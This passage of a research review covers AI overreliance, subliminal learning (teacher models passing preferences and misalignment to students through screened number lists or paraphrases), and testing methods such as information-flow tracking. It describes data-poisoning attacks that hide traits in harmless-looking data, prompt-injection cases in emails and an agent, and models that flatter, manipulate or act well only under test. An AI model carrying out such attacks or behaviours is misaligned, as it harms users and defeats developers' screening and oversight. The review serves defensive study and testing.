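Most of these studies asked people about their reliance, but *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) recorded what people did. Participants had to answer questions about a video and could either watch the relevant part or ask an AI. Over three rounds, the share who asked the AI without watching rose by 15% for short videos and 17% for long ones. Asking without watching is very close to the definition of reliance as following advice without checking it.

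When the AI switched from helpful to deceptive answers about short videos, however, the share of participants who asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. Oberman's rule does not include this reaction, because under it reliance fades at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad. Real people can apparently notice bad advice and start checking, although most participants here did not.

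None of this evidence covers months of advice. In a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, one group grew more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependency. That result led to the one-year follow-up in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which looked for what predicts problematic use. The best-supported claim in the model is therefore that some forms of reliance rise over days or weeks of use. There is no good estimate of how fast they rise or at what level they stop rising.

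### Whether dependence costs approval

In the model, a message that builds dependence earns the adviser less approval at first, and the adviser recovers the loss later, which is why patience matters so much in the results. But the evidence suggests that the initial loss may be small or absent.

Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people briefly try all three versions of the model, without labels, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The affirming version was chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential are consistent with this preference, though the same reservations about cause apply.

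Sharma and colleagues tested the training signal more directly. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so on these prompts the model neither penalised such replies nor clearly favoured them.

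If *c* is zero, Oberman's threshold for γ is also zero. Any adviser whose reward depended even slightly on later rounds would then gain by building dependence, even in sessions of only two rounds. If replies that build dependence get more approval immediately, the adviser would gain from them even if later rounds didn't affect its reward. Training on ratings of single replies would then be enough to produce such replies, without any planning by the model. The problem would be more likely than the worked example suggests, and shortening sessions would no longer prevent it.

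### Wiping the chatbot's memory

Oberman calls the reset a memory wipe. But ε describes the person, and wiping a chatbot's memory clears only the text its software has saved.

Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, yet people still felt better understood by the AI over the weeks. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, willingness to take advice rose among people whose model remembered nothing, and it did not rise detectably faster among people whose model had a memory. So although a temporary chat or an expiry date for saved notes can stop a false memory from spreading, it probably does little to reduce a user's trust.

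A reset in Oberman's sense would have to change what the person does. The accounts department could switch the assistant off for one week a month and have its staff check every invoice by hand. This would show whether they still know how and give them some practice, though work would be slower that week. Nobody in these studies tried this, so we don't know whether staff would keep checking once the assistant was switched back on.

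## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

When a vendor trains its next assistant on saved conversations, the old assistant's replies can affect people who never talked to it. Developers also have models write training data on purpose, for instance to make a cheaper version of a large model. In this process, called distillation, a teacher model generates the data and a student model learns from it.

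Developers usually filter such data before training to remove harmful or low-quality text. This works only if what makes the data harmful is visible in the text. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that does not mention the trait.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described the first experiments of this kind. Their main one worked as follows:

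1. The researchers gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher for number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so that no words got through.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This copy was the student, and it never saw the instruction about owls.
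5. They asked the student many questions such as what its favourite animal was.

Nature published a later version of the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student based on GPT-4.1 named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Both students learned from lists of numbers, so fine-tuning on numbers cannot by itself explain the difference.

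The researchers also tried a teacher they had fine-tuned to be misaligned, meaning it readily gave harmful or unethical answers. They removed numbers with bad associations (including 666 and 911, according to Scientific American), but the student still began to give harmful answers.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning on maths problems. In one reasoning test, the teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned on other subjects too. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Training data can therefore cause misalignment even after it has been screened.

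The filters probably didn't miss hidden references to the trait. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples themselves and asked other language models to look for the trait, but neither method reliably found it. Better evidence comes from changing the student. Numbers written by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the numbers had contained a disguised reference to owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to pick it up too.

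GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other through unrelated training data. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore says the effect needs base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

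### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. It concerns gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's weights (its internal numbers) in the direction that most reduces the error.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is 3*a* + *b*, and its answer to an unrelated number question is *a* + 2*b*. Training the teacher to like owls changes its weights to *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, which raises its liking from 0 to 1. This also changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 0.5, although nobody trained it to change that answer.

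The student also starts with *a* and *b* at 0, and learns to copy the answer 0.5. One step of gradient descent (on half the squared error, at a learning rate of 0.1) moves it to *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10. Its answer is now 0.25, and its liking for owls has also risen to 0.25, though its training data contained only a number.

A student that starts from different values has no such tendency. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, for example, its answer is 1, so it has to lower that answer to copy the teacher. The same kind of step then reduces its liking for owls by 0.25.

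Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the theorem for models of any size. Let Δθ_T be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔθ_T. The student's first step in copying them is proportional to JᵀJΔθ_T. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's change gives:

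Δθ_Tᵀ(JᵀJΔθ_T) = ‖JΔθ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it cannot be negative, which means the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step that reduced some error L_T, such as its error on questions about owls, the student's step cannot increase L_T, whatever the training data are about.

The theorem has three conditions. Teacher and student must start from the same weights. Both must move only a little, because the formula treats the outputs as straight-line functions of the weights. The outputs the student copies must also reflect the teacher's change, or the expression above is zero. In the two-weight model, an answer of *a* − 3*b* would be 0 for both teacher and student, so the student would learn nothing.

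### From one step to many

Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the theorem's guarantee covers only the first. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined the later steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

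Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, against 10% for guessing, though its training had not included any digits. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, but they agreed slightly in 78% of the steps.

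When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three outputs just as well. So in this network, a very small agreement repeated over many steps caused the transfer.

Zhang and Chen found limits to this effect in similar networks. As the teacher moved further from the starting point it shared with the student, the student first learned more from it and then less, as expected from a theorem about small changes. They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had the student copy only its outputs for handwritten digits. In an ordinary narrow network, the student made the mistake about 40% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion, because the outputs for digits contained almost no information about the clothing.

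### Whether it is an artifact of LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources because it leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how many independent directions that addition can take.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on this method. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. As they raised the rank, transfer first grew and then shrank. It peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for a preference for eagles, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

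The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, a student fine-tuned with this prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. The same student mentioned them in 12.9% of answers with no system prompt and 19.9% with a prompt calling it ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA addition on only where the model was processing the word "Qwen". This restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, which suggests that the preference had become tied to the student's own name.

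*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models. It attributes the effect to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that changes the model's behaviour when the activity is pushed along it. The instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's activity in such a direction, and the student learns to reproduce the push.

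Two later papers contradict the claim about full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred a preference under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, did the same in Qwen2.5-7B by using more data. A fully fine-tuned student trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, but the preference transferred strongly with 500,000 lists.

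Feng and colleagues also explain the rise and fall that Nief and colleagues saw. The earlier experiments used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for every rank. Low ranks need larger steps, so they barely learned at that rate. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256.

Transfer therefore does not require LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier when there are few examples. Even if the effect had occurred only with LoRA, that would have been only mildly reassuring, because many commercial fine-tuning services use it.

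The finding that transfer depends on matching prompts has held up better, but it offers less protection than it may seem to. Nief and colleagues found that preferences for some animals transferred even with an empty system prompt, because the student had tied the preference to the formatting markers that appear in every chat.

### Why constraints strengthen the effect

The main finding of Feng and colleagues, published in November 2026, is that regularisation makes subliminal learning stronger. Regularisation means constraining a model so that it fits its training data less freely. One might expect a constrained student to change less in unrelated ways, but the researchers found the opposite with each of three constraints:

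- **A lower rank.** With the same 25,800 lists, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning.
- **A penalty on large changes.** With 10,000 lists, a student at rank 256 barely acquired the preference. With a suitable penalty, it acquired it at least about as strongly as an unpenalised student at rank 8.
- **More distinct examples.** A model can memorise a small set of lists but has to find a general pattern in a large one. Going through 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect at the higher ranks than going through 25,800 different lists twice.

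A proposed explanation is that regularisation favours simple solutions. Memorising thousands of lists takes many specific changes to the weights, whereas becoming slightly more like a model that loves cats is one general change that makes all the lists a little easier to predict.

This is still a hypothesis, and it implies that traits too complex for a low rank should pass best at a higher one. In the network that reads digits, transfer did peak at ranks of 8 to 64. For each setting, the researchers reported the result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, leaving out students that had become incoherent. The percentages show how strong the effect can get, so a developer who chose the rate for other reasons might see a weaker one.

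### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues also tested how similar the teacher and student need to be. They used sets of small models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time, such as the random starting weights or the order of the training text. One set that was supposed to vary in starting weights turned out not to, so the researchers retrained those models themselves.

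They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gain is the increase in that probability over the matching control:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
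| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

When both starting weights and data order differed, about four in five runs failed, and the typical success was tiny. But 5,010 runs succeeded, and chance would rarely have produced more than about 590 successes, so the effect is real. It was occasionally large, and the best run gained 61.1 points. In the OLMo family, the effect shrank less sharply, from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 when both the starting weights and the training text differed.

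These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared starting point is enough to push the student toward the teacher, not that it is necessary. But they contradict the stronger reading that transfer is impossible between different base models. However, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the largest gains between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability got worse.

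The match between teacher and student models mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal was fairly direct, because the probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply. People who use an advisory model usually see only its text, but a company that trains one of its own models from another can also use the probabilities.

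### What the frequencies of numbers carry

To locate the signal, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's replies. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random in the same proportions, which removed any pattern in their order. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Part of the hidden signal is therefore that a teacher with a favourite animal writes some numbers more often than it otherwise would.

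Larger models seem to differ from Pythia, where randomly drawn numbers kept much of the effect. Earlier studies found that shuffling numbers between the teacher's replies, which keeps their overall frequencies, removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains such results by treating the teacher as a random network. In this account, the trait disturbs the teacher's outputs in a way unrelated to meaning, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure will link that disturbance to the same trait. This explanation fits the larger models better than Pythia.

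A developer filtering the data could correct unusual number frequencies fairly easily, but would find it much harder to remove a pattern that is spread across whole sequences and affects only one model.

### Faithful paraphrases

Few developers train a model on lists of random numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested ordinary sentences instead. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 statements on subjects such as microscopes and told it to love a certain animal but to paraphrase each statement faithfully. Another model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases.

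When its teacher favored dolphins, this student chose them 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher did. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls.

The researchers also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the mention of dolphins alone does not explain the rise.

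The teacher may have toned down some of the insults, but this seems too rare to explain the result. A second model flagged possible cases among the accepted dolphin paraphrases, and the researchers inspected these and found softened or reversed wording in 0.3% of all the accepted dolphin paraphrases. No person checked the paraphrases that weren't flagged, so small differences in tone remain possible.

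### Phantom transfer

Some traits pass between models from different companies. In what Draganov and colleagues called phantom transfer, a teacher model is instructed to love something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers everyday requests to produce training data. A filter removes answers that mention the subject, and an AI judge that has been told the subject removes answers with even subtle signs of it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a LessWrong post, reports passing on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan in this way, through normal-looking text and between different model families.

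Feng and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on the data that Draganov and colleagues had released, report that later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the text, and that AI judges and people could often identify the preference by reading the data. These traces have ordinary meaning, so any model can learn from them. Phantom transfer is therefore probably a failure of filtering rather than evidence against the idea that the signal is specific to one model. The number lists, by contrast, contain nothing for a filter to find, but the practical result is much the same for a developer who relies on filters.

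A model can pass on a preference by selecting training data, without writing any of it. Feng and colleagues also tested a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. The teacher scores each pair by how much more strongly it would favour the preferred answer if instructed to love owls. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can come to favour owls.

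### Related traits and learned skills

Testing a student model only for the teacher's exact trait can miss part of what it picks up from the teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how the student's probabilities changed for 30 possible answers in each category. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The answer that gained most was often from the same group as the teacher's favourite, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region.

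Favourite animals are simple traits, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills are also passed on. Students became better at counting letters and learned an invented rule that turns four whole numbers into four others. None of the system prompts that the researchers tried brought the original model up to the student's level in either task. This is hard to reconcile with the steering explanation, at least in its simplest form.

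The effect also appears in images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on number sequences, then used it as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's request. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often than with the original model. Preferences for colours and styles did not carry over to the images.

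The strength of transfer varies widely and unpredictably. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight new kinds of task, including lists of names and minerals. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100%, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all.

### Ten generations

If each model helps to train the next, a trait could fade, persist or grow. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through three chains of models, each ten generations long. The first model in each chain was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on text about owls. It wrote lists of numbers, which the researchers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model. That copy wrote the lists for the next one, and so on. Only the first model in each chain was fine-tuned on text containing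 the word "owl".

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal. The first models, trained on text about owls, mentioned them in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and to 21.1% after ten. Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers, and the later decline was slow. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

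These chains were favourable cases. The filter accepted between 1.5% and 96.5% of the lists, depending on the random seed used to train the first model. The researchers chose two of the three chains because a large share of their lists passed the filter. In a separate chain, the first model kept answering in words, so very little passed the filter, and the preference died out.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. After ten generations, the shift was still more than half as large as the first model's. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but the shift remained. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model, also without a system prompt, made it mention owls in 19% of answers at the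 strongest setting, averaged across the three chains. The preference was therefore still in the tenth-generation models' weights, even when their answers didn't show it.

Each generation started from the same original model, so nothing could build up in the weights. Developers may instead keep training a single model on its own outputs. Vo and colleagues describe the closest existing experiment, by Roe and colleagues. It also restarted from the original model each time, but it used text that openly showed the trait. The seven traits tested usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew, the model's writing got worse.

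### Leakage and steganography

Leakage means that a trait affects a model's outputs as a by-product, while steganography means deliberately hiding a message in something that looks innocent. Both can produce harmless-looking number lists that change a student model trained on them, so the change in the student cannot show which one happened.

There is some reason to suspect steganography in the animal experiments. In several of these studies, the teacher was told that it loved owls or cats and was also instructed to "imbue your answers with your love for the animal". A model that then had to write only numbers might have tried to comply by encoding the animal in them.

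But traits also pass when the teacher isn't told to put them in its answers. Vo and colleagues' first models acquired their preference through fine-tuning, and the request for numbers did not mention it. The teachers in Tang and colleagues' experiments also acquired their traits through fine-tuning. The network that reads digits has no language and receives no instructions, yet its student learned to read digits from outputs that had no assigned meaning. The theorem also predicts transfer from the arithmetic of training alone. Leakage is therefore enough to explain the main results, although some teachers may have done something extra when told to imbue their answers with a trait.

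None of these studies shows a model choosing its outputs to shape a successor. In each, the researchers picked the trait, gave it to the teacher and decided to train a student on the teacher's outputs. As with persuasion, a convincing test would leave the trait out of the teacher's instructions. The teacher's outputs would then have to change when it learned that they would train another model, and they would have to push the student towards something the teacher favoured.

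Nief and colleagues warn that someone could use this effect deliberately. An attacker could have a model with a chosen trait write harmless-looking data, then publish the data for others to train on. The attacker would be hiding the trait in the data on purpose, which is steganography, but the model would pass it on unintentionally. The attack would be unreliable unless the attacker knew the victim's base model and roughly how the victim would fine-tune it.

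### What a developer can do

The simplest precaution against leakage is to use a teacher and a student with different base models. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this greatly weakens the effect but doesn't quite remove it. However, distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's. Product names are also an unreliable way to tell whether two models are related, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o show. Using different base models would not stop traces with ordinary meaning, like those in phantom transfer, or a deliberate code that other models could read.

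Developers can also check the teacher before using its data, and Gisler and colleagues think this may still be effective. If the teacher openly gives harmful answers, developers don't need to find the harm in its number lists. This check fails if the teacher behaves well during tests and badly elsewhere, a possibility that especially worried Cloud and colleagues.

Changing the training method is less dependable. Liminal training, which keeps the student close to the original model at first and then gradually relaxes that constraint, had reduced transfer in small language models. But when Kitkana and Arora tried it on their digit network, the student's accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Full fine-tuning on a small data set prevented transfer in several experiments, but it needs more computing resources than LoRA, and traits still transferred when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists.

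The same data can be nearly harmless in one training run and strongly change a model in another. It therefore makes little sense to approve a data set once for every use. Even training a student model on the data as a trial would be informative only if the trial used the same base model and settings as the real run.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a vendor that trains on saved conversations. The assistant that wrote the replies may well share a base model with its successor, and there could be millions of examples. Both conditions favour transfer. But in the experiments, all the examples usually came from a single teacher with one strong trait, whereas a vendor's data would mix replies from several versions of the assistant with text by users and other authors. Vo and colleagues list the effect of such mixing as an open question. A trait might become too diluted to pass on, or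 several sources might reinforce it.

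## Tests that can find these routes

The usual way to test an advisory model is to ask it a set of questions and mark the answers. This catches errors visible in the answer, such as a bank account number the tester knows to be wrong, but it doesn't account for who or what receives the answer. The number lists in the owl experiments would have passed any inspection of their text, because the effect appeared only when someone trained another model on them. The assistant's late-fee formula would get the same mark whether an employee reads it in a chat window or the payment system applies it to several hundred accounts overnight. A tester who collected ChatGPT's replies as plain text could not have found the flaw in its web page preview, because the flaw was in the software that displayed the replies.

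### Testing the recipient along with the model

A test that includes the recipient has five steps:

1. List every program, data store, person and training run that receives the output.
2. Draw the path from the output, through each recipient, to the effects it could have.
3. Connect the model to the real recipient, or a close copy of it, in a setting where mistakes do no harm.
4. Run the same test with a control, in which something else replaces the model's output.
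5. Measure the effect itself, such as the money paid, and compare the two results.

To test the late-fee formula, the company could run last year's invoices through two copies of its payment system, neither connected to the bank. One copy would use the assistant's formula and the other a formula that an accountant had checked. The company would then compare the payments.

The test could easily go wrong at the first step by leaving out the payment system, whose builders did not know that a model would write formulas for it. Programmers have tools that automatically follow data through software, but *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two established ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, stop tracking data when it enters a language model. In the personal assistant OpenClaw, one such path ran from a stranger's message, through the model, to a command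 that could expose the computer's password file.

The researchers' method, PRISM, sorts each piece of input into one of 25 categories, according to how much of it survives in the reply and whether the reply is prose, structured data or something a computer can run. In a test of tracing untrusted data, PRISM scored 81.7% on a measure that penalises both missed paths and false alarms, compared with 47.5% for assuming that all input reaches the reply. PRISM also found the dangerous path in all six OpenClaw vulnerabilities that the researchers tried, and correctly raised no alarm on the repaired versions. But it analyses programs, so it would miss a path that depends on an employee copying a formula by hand.

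For the third step, *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) replaced email, calendar and code-sharing services with imitations that accepted the same requests and replied in the same format. An attack could then "steal" a calendar without exposing anyone's data.

A test copy of a system can only reveal effects that pass through the parts it includes. Check Point found the hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts by using two accounts that shared OpenAI's package store. A test with one account and its own private store would not have revealed it.

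The choice of control affects what the result means, as with the neutral chats in the petition experiments. A publisher could withhold some forecasts at random and compare outcomes with and without publication. That is practical for weekly sales forecasts in 2,000 shops, but not for a forecast that a single bank might suffer a run.

### Causal influence diagrams

When the second step shows that an output can affect the world, a causal influence diagram can help determine whether that effect could increase the model's reward. The diagram shows the model's decision, its reward and other relevant factors, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a factor to the decision means that the model has that information when it decides.

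Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, applied this to a question-answering system. Someone asks for the price of a share one week from now, and the system earns a reward if its answer proves correct. The reward depends on the query, the answer and the state of the world a week later, so each of these has an arrow to the reward. People also read the answer and trade on it, which adds an arrow from the answer to the world state. The diagram then contains this path:

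answer → world state → reward

Everitt and colleagues proved that a system can gain from controlling some part of the diagram only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. Before looking for this chain, they delete arrows that carry useless information to the decision. The first arrow in the path gives the system a way to change the world, and the second means that it could gain by making the world match its answer.

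Cutting either arrow removes the danger. If nobody reads the answer, the first arrow disappears, and the system cannot change the world even though it would still gain from doing so. If the operators give the same reward whatever happens, the second arrow disappears, and the system gains nothing by moving the share price, though its answer can still move it. The counterfactual oracle makes one of these two cuts at random each time.

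The same method works for the invoice assistant. If its vendor trains it on users' ratings, arrows lead from the answer to the employee's opinion and from her opinion to the reward, so the assistant could gain by flattering her. If she rates the answer before she pays anything, no arrow leads from the payment to the reward. The assistant has nothing to gain from a wrong payment, but a mistyped digit or a prompt injection can still cause one. These diagrams show incentives, but they don't show accidents or outside attacks. They also wouldn't show traits that pass to a student model as a by-product of training.

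A path to the reward shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether the incentive exists, and how strong it is, depends on quantities such as how many people trade on the forecast. The person drawing the diagram can also leave out an arrow. Few people would draw one from a player's moves in a Super Mario game to the game's program, but the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A diagram also covers only the rewards its author knows about. Some researchers develop separate protocols that assume a model may work against its overseers.

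### Data-flow tracing

Data-flow tracing labels data with where it came from and where it may go. A typical label records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data. Anything made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both, and the summary is untrusted if either document is.

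*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise her emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains a hidden instruction to send her top email to an attacker. A filter might miss the instruction, but labels that track where data came from work without detecting it. The email came from an untrusted source, so whatever the model writes after reading it is also labelled untrusted. A fixed rule can then stop the software from sending anything to an outside address.

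FLOWSH, a system by Kim and colleagues, does this for commands that an AI agent runs on a computer. It runs each command in a sandbox, notes every file the command opens and every outside computer it contacts, and combines their labels, so it doesn't have to predict what the command will do. It keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it and otherwise asks the user. Outgoing messages can't be undone, so FLOWSH checks each one before it leaves. The labels stay with the files, so a document based on an untrusted web page is still untrusted in a new session weeks later.

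The researchers compared FLOWSH with a sandbox that had no tracing and asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. They used 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench, and ran each three times with GPT-6.2 Sol:

| | Office, no tracing | Office, FLOWSH | Terminal-Bench, no tracing | Terminal-Bench, FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
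| Runs completed | 96.1% | 88.2% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed run | 6.7 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Typical time per completed run | 52 s | 65 s | 94 s | 126 s |

FLOWSH also made the model process 55% more text on office tasks and 24% more on Terminal-Bench. About a quarter of FLOWSH's failures on Terminal-Bench occurred because some tasks needed a program to keep running, but FLOWSH shuts down every program a command started as soon as the command ends.

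In return, the user has far fewer requests to consider. In 39 of the 45 runs in which an attack reached the model, FLOWSH's first request was about the attack. But the requests were answered by a simulated approver that always decided correctly, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether real people would do better with fewer requests. With no approver, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of the office runs.

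The labels also depend on the settings. In the Terminal-Bench tests, everything from a package registry counted as trusted, so a harmful package an attacker had registered under an invented name would have too. FLOWSH monitors only what happens inside its sandbox, so it would lose track of the late-fee formula if the employee copied it by hand into her workbook. If the model got a formula wrong while using trusted data, the formula would still be labeled as trusted.

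Tracing also becomes less precise when data pass through a model, because the software usually cannot tell which parts of the prompt the model used. The safe choice is to give the reply every label attached to the prompt, but this restricts some replies unnecessarily. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sightline* that 12% to 14% of the inputs to model calls in real open-source programs did not reach the output. Their tool estimates which inputs mattered from the model's attention, the part of its calculation that moves information between positions in the text. When they set it to miss about 1% of the real connections, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. An operator protecting bank details might still prefer to keep the false connections rather than risk missing a real one.

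The same research found a problem with the obvious test, which is to remove one input and see whether the output changes. If the prompt contains the same information twice, removing one copy may change nothing. On such prompts, the test scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where guessing scores 50. The accounts employee could wrongly conclude that the note about routine invoices didn't matter if she deleted it while the assistant could still read an old chat with the same remark.

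### Measuring the effect on people

Scoring a model's replies would be a much cheaper way to test persuasion than recruiting people to read them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such scores predict how far people's beliefs move. Each of 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges. For some participants, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. The researchers designed the study around PUPPET, their own classification of emotional manipulation, and the resulting benchmark links each conversation to the participant's change in belief.

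The researchers applied nine scores from earlier methods for judging manipulative, deceptive or persuasive text. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. These methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, but a reader can ignore an obvious trick or be swayed by a reply that contains none.

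Four models did better when the researchers gave them the conversation and the participant's first rating and asked them to predict the second. The correlations between predicted and actual change were 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's typical error, calculated so that large misses count more, was 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone. Adding participants' personality scores and other personal details did not consistently help. All four models are old now, and newer ones may predict better.

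In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen explains that a model's text is a poor guide to its influence because influence depends on who the user is, what she already believes, how long she uses the system, and the context. An automated test can show that a model produces persuasive arguments, but not how well they work on a particular reader. Gausen therefore regards randomised trials with real people as the gold standard, although they are the most complex and expensive of the methods she lists.

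Trials also have to last long enough to show effects that develop over time. In a month-long trial with 3,500 people, the institute's researchers varied how strongly a model encouraged users to form a relationship with it. Participants came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting benefit, so ratings collected straight after a conversation would have been misleading. A check at launch would likewise underestimate reliance that grows with use.

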